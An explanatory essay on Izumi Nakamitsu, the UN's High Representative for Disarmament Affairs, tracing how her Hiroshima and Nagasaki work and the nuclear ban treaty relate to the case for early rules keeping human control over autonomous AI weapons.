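# Izumi Nakamitsu on Hiroshima, Nagasaki and early rules for AI weapons

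## A Japanese national speaking for the United Nations

Izumi Nakamitsu, born in Tokyo in 1963, has been the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs since March 2017. She holds the rank of under-secretary-general and heads the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The office deals with nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons and, more recently, with the limits governments should put on AI in their armed forces, above all on weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Most years in August she travels to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the United States dropped atomic bombs in 1945, and reads out a message from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres.

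Nakamitsu wants states to agree on rules for AI weapons before such weapons spread. Her argument is easy to associate with Hiroshima because she speaks every summer at the atomic bomb memorials. Whether nuclear history supports the argument is a separate question, and answering it requires keeping track of who said what.

### From refugee work to disarmament

She came to disarmament late in her career. Her first UN jobs were with the refugee agency, UNHCR, which sent her to the former Yugoslavia, Turkey and northern Iraq. She then worked on UN reform in the Secretary-General's office. After that she spent six years at an intergovernmental institute for democracy in Stockholm, and from 2005 to 2008 she taught international relations at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo. In 2008 she returned to the UN as a director in the peacekeeping department, responsible for Asia and the Middle East. From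 2014 she ran the crisis response unit of the UN Development Programme.

Nothing in that list is about arms control. Soon after taking office, she gave an interview to the Japanese foreign-affairs magazine *Gaiko* (外交), published as 「ドアを開ける」ように軍縮を進展させよう (2017), or roughly "Let's move disarmament forward as if opening a door". She said her first reaction to Guterres's offer was "What?" He told her twice that he wanted somebody who would shake the organisation up. She asked whether it mattered that she knew nothing about arms control. He answered that each field already had its experts, and that he needed political judgement and negotiating skill at the top.

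The briefings that followed surprised her because so much of the work was not nuclear. In the interview she already listed cyber operations, AI, the peaceful use of space, unmanned weapons and robots as fields where member states agreed that they needed some framework for talks and had barely begun. She admitted that her own office had not yet done anything in these fields. She saw a need to steer technologies like AI towards peaceful uses while also regulating them, which would take a sense of balance. She also wanted Japan to lead in these fields because, she said, it is a peaceful nation. She did not mention the atomic bombings.

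She still held the post on 25 August 2026, when the UN's training and research institute gave her full title in an account of an event in Hiroshima (UNITAR, 2026). Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor can appoint someone else.

### An international official

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the Secretary-General and UN staff to seek or take instructions from any government, including their own. They must also avoid any action that might reflect on their position as international officials. Under the same article, member states agree to respect the international character of the staff's work and not to try to influence them in it.

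Nakamitsu therefore does not speak for Japan. She answers to the Secretary-General, and the Japanese government cannot give her orders. In 2017 she told *Gaiko* that Japan's domestic situation was what she understood least and that she was trying to study it. Her nationality probably gets her closer attention from the Japanese press, but it gives her no authority over Japanese policy. On the nuclear ban treaty, she has publicly asked the government for something that it has refused.

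### The treaties and the weapons

The older of the two nuclear treaties relevant here is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all members must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission counts 191 parties in its short guide to the treaty, *核兵器不拡散条約（NPT）*. India, Pakistan and Israel are not among them.

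The younger treaty is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which owes much to the testimony of people who survived the bombings. States adopted it in July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with one abstention, and it entered into force in January 2021. Its members may not develop, test, produce, possess or use nuclear weapons, or threaten to use them. No nuclear-armed state has joined. According to *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026), the treaty had 75 parties by late 2026, and another 26 countries had signed without ratifying.

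An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN diplomats call these lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. A drone that circles an area until its software detects a tank, then dives at it, is an autonomous weapon, but a drone whose pilot picks out the tank on a screen is not. Military AI is a wider term for everything armed forces do with AI, including intelligence and planning, so it also covers a program that only suggests targets to an officer. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they add separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers.

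### The bombings and the ceremonies

The first bomb exploded over Hiroshima at 8:15 a.m. on 6 August 1945, and the second over Nagasaki on 9 August. UN News' *Hiroshima fosters hope, 81 years on from nuclear catastrophe* (2026) gives estimates of about 120,000 deaths from the two blasts, a similar number of later deaths from burns and radiation injuries, and 650,000 survivors, known in Japanese as *hibakusha*. The cities' own estimates, which count deaths through the end of 1945, are roughly 140,000 for Hiroshima and 74,000 for Nagasaki.

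Nakamitsu first went to the August ceremonies as High Representative in 2017. In 2018 she represented Guterres in Hiroshima, and he attended the Nagasaki ceremony himself. She delivered his message in Nagasaki in 2021 (Global Issues, *UN pledges full support to Nagasaki voices*, 2021). In 2023 she was in Hiroshima again, but a storm kept her from Nagasaki, according to Spotlight Nepal (2023). In 2024 she delivered his messages in both Hiroshima (United Nations, *Secretary-General's message to the Hiroshima Peace Memorial on the 79th Anniversary*, 2024) and Nagasaki. She read his messages in both cities again in 2025 and 2026.

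These texts are Guterres's. The clearest proof is a sentence Nakamitsu read out in Nagasaki on 9 August 2026 from the United Nations' *Message to the Nagasaki Peace Memorial on the 81st Anniversary* (2026): "I was deeply honoured to be the first UN Secretary-General to visit Nagasaki". The "I" cannot be Nakamitsu. Her staff may well help to draft such messages, but they go out under Guterres's name and commit him.

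News reports often attribute Guterres's words to Nakamitsu. UN News noted that she was speaking on his behalf in Hiroshima in 2026, but still put "she warned" after his lines about the reversal of arsenal reductions, the threat to the norm against nuclear testing and $2.9 trillion in military spending. Prensa Latina's *UN warns of risk of nuclear conflict* (2025) had done much the same a year earlier. Adnkronos' *Hiroshima Mayor Urges World Leaders to Work for Nuclear Abolition* (2026) correctly attributed the words to Guterres, in a message "read by" Nakamitsu. The error is harmless for most purposes, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what Nakamitsu herself thinks the bombings teach, because the most solemn sentences attributed to her are not hers.

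The two kinds of speech also differ in content. In the messages of 2025 and 2026, Guterres singles out neither Japan nor any other government, though in both 2026 texts he wants action "especially" from the states that possess nuclear weapons. In 2025 he named the NPT as central and the TPNW as a complement to it, but in 2026 he referred only to the "global disarmament regime". Nakamitsu's own remarks during these visits are more pointed. *Izumi Nakamitsu, U.N. Under-Secretary-General, stresses nuclear disarmament in Hiroshima* (Akechi, 2018) reports that in 2018 she said disarmament needed political will from countries like the United States and Russia, and that she told journalists what she expected of Tokyo.

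Guterres does not mention AI, autonomous weapons or any other new military technology in four of the ceremony messages: the 2026 Nagasaki message, the United Nations' *Message at the Hiroshima Peace Memorial on the 81st Anniversary* (2026), the *Message to Hiroshima Peace Memorial on the 80th Anniversary* (2025) and the *Message to Nagasaki Peace Memorial on the 80th Anniversary* (2025). Anyone who wants to connect those ceremonies with rules for AI weapons has to rely on what Nakamitsu has said elsewhere.

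### What she asks of Japan

Her requests to Japan have been modest and fairly steady. In the 2017 interview, weeks before states adopted the TPNW, she told *Gaiko* that there were many routes to nuclear disarmament, that staying outside the ban treaty did not mean a country opposed disarmament, and that the NPT remained the cornerstone. In Hiroshima a year later, she described the world as divided over the new treaty and, in Akechi's account, called on Japan to help bridge the divide, as its government had said it would. Speaking to reporters in Tokyo in 2023, she welcomed the statement on nuclear disarmament that the G7 leaders, including Japan's, had issued at their Hiroshima summit. She also asked them for concrete action, Spotlight Nepal reported.

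In 2025 she made a more definite request. At a news conference at the Foreign Press Center Japan, she urged Tokyo to attend the TPNW's first review conference, due in 2026, as an observer. The Japan Times gives the date only as a Monday in the 80th anniversary year, but it was probably in August, since she had recently been to Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the Osaka World Expo. Observers attend without joining the treaty, so this was a much smaller request than the survivors' call for Japan to ratify it. She called Japan one of the UN's "most trusted and reliable" members and thought such countries could do a lot while the larger powers were at odds. She also said the NPT would weaken unless its own 2026 review conference produced some result.

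In April 2026, shortly before the NPT conference, the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), a Tokyo think tank, published *At a Time of Nuclear Uncertainty*, an interview with Nakamitsu by its research fellow Umi Ariga. Nakamitsu was gloomier by then. In a summary that her office, UNODA, published under the same title, she says that the whole system of disarmament and arms control has been weakening for several years, and that the causes include emerging technologies, geopolitical tension and arms races. She also recognised growing cynicism among non-aligned countries without nuclear weapons, which see disarmament going backwards. The summary refers readers to the video for her views on Japan's own role. The NPT conference then ended without an agreed final document, the third in a row to do so, as GetHiroshima's *81 Years On* (2026) notes.

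On 6 August 2026, the day she read Guterres's message in Hiroshima, Nakamitsu also spoke for herself at a public event there that young people had prepared with UNITAR. After four months of study, they had concluded that nuclear deterrence was a main obstacle to disarmament. Deterrence is the idea that a country stays safe because attackers fear nuclear retaliation. Nakamitsu sat on the panel and gave the closing remarks. She urged the young people to think critically and keep some humility, and she praised them for concentrating on trust. She also tentatively suggested that Northeast Asia could set up a standing forum where governments discuss security, which "may even lead to the creation of nuclear-weapon-free zones", regions whose states agree to keep nuclear weapons out. This practical suggestion, which directly concerned Japan, appears in neither of that year's ceremony messages.

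### Why Japan stays out

Japan has no nuclear weapons and relies on extended deterrence, an American promise to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The government's objection to the TPNW starts from this reliance. The Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament calls the treaty important, a possible "exit" into a world without nuclear weapons. But it argues that a complete ban is incompatible with deterrence, so the nuclear-weapon states will not join under present conditions, and that disarmament without them is hard to achieve. Japan therefore prefers to work through the NPT, to which the five nuclear-weapon states belong. Officials call this approach "realistic and practical". Critics consider the phrase a euphemism for dependence on the US umbrella. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations argued in a 2025 resolution, described by GetHiroshima, that disarmament on terms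 the nuclear states find agreeable is next to impossible while they rely so heavily on their arsenals.

The government's argument is a coherent reason for not joining the TPNW, since a country that counts on an ally's readiness to use nuclear weapons can hardly sign a treaty against using them. It is a weaker reason for not observing, which was all that Nakamitsu had asked. Germany is also under the American nuclear umbrella and has attended TPNW meetings as an observer. *Foreign Minister announces non-participation in TPNW* (Miyano and Nakagawa, 2025) reports that Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba looked into this precedent. His government still stayed away from the March 2025 meeting, as Japan had in 2022 and 2023. The Japan Times (2025) reported that this went against the wishes of its coalition partner Komeito and of Nihon Hidankyo, the survivors' organisation that had just won the Nobel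 Peace Prize. Foreign Minister Takeshi Iwaya said that even observing could get in the way of keeping Japan safe. That claim depends on how allies and adversaries would interpret Japan's attendance or absence, which is hard to test.

The Japan Times wrote in 2025 that Tokyo had already decided not to attend the 2026 review conference. If so, the government did not make the decision public. In April 2026 the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki asked the new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, to send an observer, but she would not say whether she would, Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Mum on Japan Attendance at Nuke Ban Treaty Meeting*. The government formally refused on 24 November, six days before the conference opened. Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi said that attending "would send the wrong message" and that extended deterrence was necessary in an increasingly severe security environment,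 according to Jiji's *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026). Hiroshima's mayor, Kazumi Matsui, replied that the decision was clearly contrary to what the hibakusha wanted.

The conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Survivors and opposition lawmakers from Japan attended, but the Japanese government did not. Asagiri writes that Takaichi's cabinet was meanwhile considering a written emergency exception to the last of Japan's three non-nuclear principles (not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or let them into the country), although Takaichi had affirmed the principles in Hiroshima that August. In their closing declaration, quoted in Jiji's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), the states parties attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and called on every country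 outside the treaty to join. *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reported that same week that the UN had adopted a resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons.

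## The humanitarian approach and its extension to AI weapons

The TPNW's members applied what diplomats call the humanitarian approach when they rejected nuclear deterrence in December 2026. It means judging a weapon first by what it does to people, and only then by its military or deterrent value. Supporters of the treaty think the effects of nuclear weapons are reason enough to reject them, because no military purpose could justify those effects.

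Deterrence reasoning starts with the bomb's effect on the adversary. If a bomb that could kill a hundred thousand people never explodes because the other side fears it, it has served its purpose and may have prevented a war. Supporters of deterrence and of the humanitarian approach can accept the same account of what happened in Hiroshima. Deterrence even depends on that account, since a mild threat wouldn't frighten anyone. The two sides disagree about how likely the threat is to fail, and about whether a government may take that risk for everyone who would suffer if it did.

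Guterres told the review conference in a video message that only eliminating nuclear weapons guarantees that nobody will use them again, as allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026) reported. Defenders of deterrence can point out that no state has used one in war since 1945. The treaty's members dispute deterrence on security grounds too. In their declaration, quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, they call nuclear weapons a threat "to the security of every state".

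Nakamitsu treats humanitarian concern and national security as compatible. In a conversation recorded in June 2020 with Fumihiko Yoshida, director of Nagasaki University's nuclear abolition research centre, she called disarmament a tool of security. She accepted that international law allows states to have armed forces for self-defence, but the pandemic had shown her how fragile security is when it relies on military power alone. She wanted the concept of security to centre on people. She conceded that 75 years without the use of nuclear weapons might have dulled the public's sense of danger.

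### From testimony to treaty

Evidence of the bombings' effects first came from survivors and now often comes second-hand. Tadako Kawazoe, who chairs a survivors' group in Nagasaki, was a year old in August 1945 and remembers nothing of the bombing. Her 16-year-old aunt was feeding her lunch at the time. Kawazoe campaigns using testimony and notes from her aunt and mother, according to Jiji Press' *Nagasaki Hibakusha Urges Pursuit of Peace, Not War Preparations* (2026).

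Human Rights Watch's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopted* (2017) traces the TPNW to more than 70 years of activism that began with the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and more directly to a process that began in Oslo in 2013. Norway held a conference there that March on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. Mexico held a second in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria held a third in Vienna that December. Diplomats at these meetings discussed burns, radiation, hospitals and food supplies instead of the warheads, missiles and doctrines they usually discuss at nuclear talks.

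The Norwegian chair concluded in Oslo that probably no state or international body could cope adequately with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion. This was important to the argument because a government cannot claim that it would limit the harm afterwards if nobody can bring relief. Austria pledged in Vienna to work to fill the "legal gap" around nuclear weapons, and more than a hundred other governments later joined the pledge. Nakamitsu told Yoshida that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had done very important research on the weapons' effects while the treaty was taking shape.

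In July 2017, after four weeks of negotiations, only the Netherlands voted against the nuclear ban treaty and only Singapore abstained, according to UN News' *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons*. Besides possession and use, the treaty bans stationing nuclear weapons on a member's territory and helping others with prohibited activities, according to Article 36's *States adopt treaty banning nuclear weapons*. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Draft Treaty to Prohibit Nuclear Weapons adopted by 122 Countries* (2017) describes two other duties, to help people harmed by nuclear use or testing and to clean up contaminated land. These duties show the treaty's humanitarian origin most clearly.

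Members can carry out those duties without waiting for the nuclear powers, though they have been slow to do so. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members agreed at the 2026 review conference on an international mechanism to help victims, but did not settle its long-term funding. Nakamitsu took part in the closing press conference. The day before, she had met delegates from Nihon Hidankyo and Gensuikyo, another Japanese campaign against nuclear weapons, at UN headquarters, according to the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata* (2026).

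### How Nakamitsu explained the treaty in 2017

A month after the vote, on 6 August 2017, Nakamitsu read out Guterres's message in Hiroshima and then gave an interview to the city's daily newspaper, the *Chugoku Shimbun*. In Kanazaki and Mizukawa's *Interview with Izumi Nakamitsu* (2017), she said that states and campaigners with "a humanitarian viewpoint" had taken the initiative, and that the hibakusha had a "significant and positive influence" on the success of the negotiations. She thought it immensely important that a treaty banned nuclear weapons comprehensively for the first time.

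Nakamitsu was unlikely to play down the survivors' part when speaking as a UN official to Hiroshima's newspaper on the anniversary, but she gave much the same account later, though again to Japanese audiences. In *Building the Culture of Peace* (2020), an interview with Seikyo Shimbun, the daily newspaper of the Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai, she named Setsuko Thurlow, a Hiroshima survivor, as an important spokesperson before the treaty's adoption. She also gave non-governmental organisations much of the credit for the earlier treaties against landmines and cluster munitions.

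Besides the survivors' influence, Nakamitsu cited the failure of the 2015 NPT review conference. In the 2017 interview, she said it had created strong momentum for a ban because states saw that they needed something to complement the NPT. It is hard to know whether moral pressure or diplomatic frustration would have been enough alone.

Nakamitsu was already worried that the treaty's supporters and opponents had stopped talking to each other because the opponents objected so strongly. She said that "simply urging the nuclear powers to ratify the treaty is not enough", and suggested that Japan could get them to take concrete steps at the next NPT review conference.

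### A ban without the bomb's owners

The obvious objection to the TPNW is that it binds no nuclear-armed state. This is legally correct, since a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the countries that voted for this one had no nuclear weapons to give up. Sanders-Zakre (2017) wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* that the nuclear-weapon states and their allies called the treaty irrelevant and possibly dangerous. According to Oman Observer's *Front Stories*, they argued that it would do nothing to reduce the world's roughly 15,000 nuclear weapons.

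Supporters reply that the treaty stigmatises nuclear weapons. Once enough countries treat them as illegitimate, investors, manufacturers and voters may turn away from them, and governments may find them harder to defend. Nakamitsu gave an example of this kind of pressure in *Elle Japan* (2020), though not as a defence of the TPNW. She said that General Electric stopped making nuclear weapons after investors withdrew their money, and that public opinion had pushed other large companies out of missiles and cluster bombs.

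The example only partly supports the reply. Campaigners did influence a large company, but General Electric left the nuclear weapons business in the early 1990s, long before the TPNW, and the United States kept its arsenal. The treaty's members expressed alarm in their 2026 declaration at growing reliance on deterrence and the modernisation of arsenals. Stigma may work slowly, but almost six years after the treaty took effect, it has not visibly changed the policy of any nuclear-armed government.

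### Protecting people, from Bosnia to AI

Elsewhere in the *Elle Japan* interview, Nakamitsu explained this view of weapons, saying that disarmament rests on both security and humanitarian principles and that protecting people, especially civilians, is always at the centre of her thinking. She acknowledged that if the UN completely alienates the superpowers, even work that could have succeeded will fail. But she said the UN must still say what needs saying, because it has to defend human-centred values.

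Nakamitsu drew on her years with UNHCR. In Tuzla, Bosnia, she met a displaced grandmother whose father had fought in the First World War, whose husband had fought in the Second, and who had sent her son and grandson to the Bosnian war. Nakamitsu said this was when she really understood the UN Charter's promise to save succeeding generations from war. She also remembered a Croat who hid the wife and daughter of a dead Muslim friend, at great risk to himself, and brought them to the UNHCR office to help them escape. She credits encounters like these, which had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, with keeping her motivated to work on disarmament.

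In the same article, the magazine's writer, not Nakamitsu, lists AI weapons alongside nuclear arms, small arms, cyber operations and space. Nakamitsu spoke more generally about new technologies. She said they can bring great benefits, but nobody can fully predict their effects as weapons, and part of disarmament is working out how to protect civilians from those effects.

Of these interviews, Nakamitsu linked the two subjects most clearly in the one with the *Seikyo Shimbun* in October 2020. She said that nuclear disarmament in this century would involve many new issues, including the use of AI in warfare, and that true peace requires protecting people from all such threats, but she did not say what rule should follow.

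### From civilian protection to human control

These remarks and the UN's general position can be combined into an argument for human control, but Nakamitsu does not present it as a single argument in any of the interviews.

1. Governments should judge weapons by their effects on people. Nakamitsu says this in substance when she puts people at the centre of security.
2. They must protect civilians. She says this outright in *Elle Japan*.
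3. Someone must answer for each use of force. This premise is a reconstruction, and she does not state it in the interviews of 2017 and 2020.
4. So people must keep control of decisions to use force. This conclusion is UN policy, but its derivation from the humanitarian case against nuclear weapons is also a reconstruction.

Mélanie Régimbal, who represents Nakamitsu's office in Geneva, restated the policy in August 2026. *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* (Kampmark, 2026) quotes her as calling weapons that take lives without human control and judgement "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant".

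Concern for civilians does not by itself justify requiring human control. If only the effects count, the better weapon is the one that kills fewer civilians, whether a person or a computer aims it. The case for human control therefore depends mostly on accountability, but that is not enough either, because a commander can answer for a weapon that nobody steers, such as a minefield. The argument also needs the premise that people cannot fairly answer for an attack they could neither foresee nor stop.

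That is plausible for a drone that hunts over a town for hours, but much less so for a system that shoots down incoming missiles. Fersen (2026), in *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz*, notes that the ICRC counts air defences and the protective systems on some tanks as autonomous weapons. Many of these follow simple fixed rules and use no AI. The argument is therefore about control, and AI matters because it lets weapons choose among more targets in messier places.

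### A city and a single person

Better aim would not have spared Hiroshima's civilians, because the bomb's blast and fire reached schools, hospitals and barracks alike. Nobody needs a theory of responsibility to object to harm so large and indiscriminate. Responsibility was fairly clear, since an American crew aimed the bomb and President Truman announced the attack to the world. Humans were in control from beginning to end, so although the bombing is powerful evidence of what a weapon can do to people, it does not support the claim that human control prevents atrocities.

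Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes a farmer with a shovel for a soldier with a rifle and kills him. A frightened human soldier could have made the same mistake, but the particular objection to the drone is that it is unclear who is responsible for the death. The commander relied on software that had passed its tests, the programmers had never seen the village, and the manufacturer sold a product that the army had approved. Nobody decided to kill this man, and perhaps nobody was careless.

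A related complaint is that autonomous weapons violate the victim's dignity, because no person ever considered whether the victim should live. Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, relied on something like this in August 2026 when they called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral red line". Kampmark reports that they want states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects are unpredictable. The proposed ban on targeting people does not depend on the number of deaths. In November, the CCW's members could not agree even to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

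Both complaints are open to dispute. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates does not consider its victims one by one either, and a state can accept legal responsibility for what its weapons do even if no individual soldier is to blame. The dignity argument probably persuades only people who already feel that being classified as a target by a machine and killed is worse than being killed by a shell.

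The drone's harm could grow, however, because an army may install the same software in thousands of drones, each of which can repeat the mistake. Fersen also reports the ICRC's view that the longer and more widely such weapons operate, the harder it is to predict whom they will hit. At that scale the objection is again about effects on people, as it was with nuclear weapons, but it depends on error rates that armies seldom publish.

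Nakamitsu told the *Seikyo Shimbun* that disarmament negotiators have to listen to victims, including those of landmines and small arms, because people act only once they have shared the victims' pain. Autonomous weapons, however, have no survivors' movement comparable to that of the hibakusha, and there may never be one if states agree on rules early enough.

### Would precise weapons spare civilians?

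Someone who takes civilian protection seriously might want more autonomy in weapons. Software does not panic, tire or take revenge. A drone that can tell a tank from a bus might replace a bomb that would flatten the street. It can also break off an attack when a child comes into view, because it has no life of its own to protect. If such weapons killed fewer civilians, a ban adopted on humanitarian grounds would lead to more civilian deaths.

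Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, answered in August 2026 that war today is "not a story of precision, distinction and restraints". Kampmark quotes him as describing dead civilians, displaced families, ruined hospitals and destruction that is growing faster and wider. His account is a good reason to distrust promises of clean war, but it does not show that autonomous weapons would be worse, because people still control most of the weapons that do this damage.

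A stronger reply is that a weapon can be precise without identifying its target correctly. The drone that killed the farmer hit exactly what it aimed at. Accurate weapons can also lead commanders to strike more often, and in places where they would not have dropped a large bomb, so civilian deaths could rise even if each attack killed fewer people.

These replies put the burden of proof on those who promise fewer deaths, but they do not refute the objection. Field evidence could one day show that an autonomous weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers in the same conditions. The case against that weapon would then rest on accountability and dignity alone. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a November statement, the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control". A person who merely approves whatever the software proposes would probably not provide that control.

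### Others in Japan who connect the two

Others besides Nakamitsu have linked nuclear weapons with military AI. Every year campaigners in Japan choose high-school students as peace ambassadors to carry the message of Hiroshima and Nagasaki abroad. The 22 ambassadors in 2026 came from 19 prefectures. They spent three days in Geneva from 31 August, handed the UN 63,814 signatures for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and sat in on a meeting about autonomous weapons, according to the broadcaster FNN (2026). They travelled as youth envoys of the Japanese foreign ministry, although Japan has not joined the TPNW.

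Rinako Goto, a 17-year-old from Kumamoto, told Régimbal that the risk of nuclear use was growing every year and gave the military's adoption of AI as the main example. Japan Today's *Japan youth messengers call on world to reduce risks of AI-powered military* (2026) reports that she asked for measures to reduce the risk. Régimbal agreed that much would depend on how the new technologies interact with older weapons of mass destruction. Goto worried that AI could make nuclear war more likely, which is a different argument from the one about a drone that kills the wrong person, even though the students had gone to hear diplomats discuss such drones.

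A project in Nagasaki combined the subjects in a similar way. Seven young people from the city and nine young professionals from abroad spent eight months working on emerging technologies and nuclear weapons, on passing on the city's memories, and on climate change, according to RECNA's *Assembling Peace through Dialogue* (2026).

Akira Kawasaki, a Japanese campaigner against nuclear weapons, writes a column for Nihon Hidankyo's newspaper. His September 2026 column, *AIと核兵器* ("AI and nuclear weapons"), described a July conference of Nobel laureates in Rome, which OpenAI and Anthropic also attended. The participants warned that an equally dangerous AI race was beginning as the nuclear arms race got worse. They called for a halt to both races, slower AI development with time for checks, no irresponsible use of AI in nuclear weapons systems, and the abolition of nuclear weapons.

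Asagiri (2026) previewed the gathering in *From the Nuclear Age to the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with the same comparison, starting from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Kawasaki does not discuss autonomous weapons in his account of the declaration. He hopes that controlling AI and nuclear arms will give divided governments a common problem to talk about.

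## The argument for rules before AI weapons spread

Kawasaki and the Nobel laureates openly compared the nuclear and AI races. Nakamitsu has been more guarded, and readers have to piece together her case for early rules from four claims she made in 2017 and 2018: nobody can fully foresee what new weapons technology will do, waiting while it advances makes the world less safe, no country can solve the problem alone, and people still have a chance to keep control of weapons. If all four are true, states should agree on rules soon. However, she was talking about nuclear weapons when she made the claim about waiting.

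### Four claims from 2017 and 2018

On 8 August 2017, the day before the anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing, Nakamitsu spoke in the city to Mayors for Peace, a network of cities that campaigns against nuclear weapons. In her speech, *The Imperatives for Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2017), she said military technology was changing so fast that its "full implications are not yet known". She spoke of serious concerns about whether autonomous weapons could comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war. She seemed to see AI in general as further off, but said it could greatly improve human life or, if people managed it badly, have "grave consequences for the future of humankind".

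A year later, Heigo Sato, a professor at Takushoku University, sat on a panel with Nakamitsu in Hiroshima. He noted that many of the new weapons did not exist yet, so nobody could fully understand their impact, according to UNITAR's *Disarmament Panel Discussion Held in Hiroshima* (2018). Sato still thought that states should manage these technologies before they became threats, and should at least agree to keep all weapons under human control, as UNODA's *Discussing the Disarmament Agenda with Japanese experts* (2018) reports. This is a good answer to the objection a government could raise that rules would be premature, because a rule about who decides to attack does not depend on predicting what the weapon will look like.

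Nakamitsu also said in the Nagasaki speech that, because military capabilities keep advancing, "inaction on nuclear disarmament cannot be equated with maintaining the status quo". In *UN on Nuclear Disarmament and the Ban Treaty*, Yoshida (2018) used this passage to introduce his interview with her at Nagasaki University. She was thinking of North Korea and the Middle East, and she did not apply the sentence to AI. Extending it to AI is a reconstruction, but the reasoning carries over, since armies keep improving their software in any year that passes without a rule. She also said in the speech that existing rules were in some cases struggling to keep pace with new capabilities.

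She made the other two claims in a December 2018 interview with Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, published as *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Global Peace and Security* (2019). "There is no unilateral solution", she said of emerging weapons, because they will affect every member of the UN. A military planner would probably give a different reason, which is that a country that holds back alone may face opponents who have the weapon when it does not. This risk makes an agreement more valuable but also harder to reach.

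The interviewer asked whether there was still time to build law and ethics into new weapons. Nakamitsu was hopeful that "there continues to be an opportunity" to keep humans in control and saw an emerging consensus that this was important, but she said political will was lacking. She also said that growing autonomy raised questions about human accountability for the use of force, a premise she did not use in her 2017 and 2020 interviews.

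Her hope that there was still time is the claim most likely to be out of date. On 2 March 2026 she sent a video message to the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons (UNODA, *High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu Delivers a Video Message*, 2026), so she had not given up on the talks. In an interview that September, *Newsweek Japan* (2026) paraphrased her as feeling a strong sense of crisis because the technology is advancing just as great-power rivalry is making the world less secure.

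### Treaties and promises

Nakamitsu spoke at the Hiroshima panel on 6 August 2018 to about 140 people, including survivors. According to UNODA, she warned that the weaponisation of new technologies could have a tremendous impact on international security, and she wanted companies, engineers and scientists to help work out new norms, "not limited to formal ones such as treaties". She cited Google as an example of what people outside government could do, because it had said it would no longer allow its AI in weapons, according to Morita (2018) in *Hello from UNITAR*.

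Google dropped that pledge in February 2025. A company can withdraw a promise whenever its management or market changes, whereas a state that wants to leave a treaty usually has to give notice and reasons. Voluntary norms are quicker to agree on, but the Google case is a reason to want binding rules as well. By 2024 Nakamitsu was openly hoping for negotiations on a binding treaty.

### A comparison she leaves implied

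Nakamitsu does not say in either the Nagasaki speech or the Columbia interview that rules on nuclear weapons came too late and that rules on AI must come in time, though this would be the simplest way to connect her two subjects. Neither UNODA nor UNITAR reports her saying it in Hiroshima.

She had an obvious opportunity in *Navigating the Future of Warfare*, an Envoy Magazine interview apparently from autumn 2024. When she explained that everyone who designs, tests or uses military AI must behave responsibly, the interviewer objected that responsibility was supposed to govern nuclear weapons too, and that the threat was still there 65 years later. Nakamitsu replied, "It's a first step". She agreed that technology often moves faster than multilateral talks, then turned to the danger of AI in nuclear command.

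Carnegie India, a think tank, made the comparison more directly in its notes to a podcast episode with her, *Izumi Nakamitsu on Exploring the Geopolitics of Technology* (Bhandari and Nakamitsu, 2023). The notes mention similarities between the UN's work on nuclear disarmament and the regulation of military AI, but do not explain them. Nakamitsu only implies the comparison in her own statements. It is still worth testing, because her case would be much stronger if nuclear history showed that an early start is decisive.

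### The early start of 1946

States did try to control nuclear weapons early, when only the United States had them. On 24 January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution, which set up a commission to propose, among other things, how to eliminate atomic weapons. In Nagasaki, Nakamitsu cited the resolution as the origin of the UN's two disarmament aims, eliminating weapons of mass destruction and regulating other weapons.

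That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium mine onwards, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were set up, and it refused to give up the veto. By the end of the year the plan had no real chance. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, followed by Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

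States opened the NPT for signature in 1968, 22 years after the resolution, and by then they had to accept five existing nuclear arsenals. The TPNW followed 49 years later. Between the two treaties, the world's stockpile reached about 70,000 weapons, the figure Nakamitsu gave in Nagasaki.

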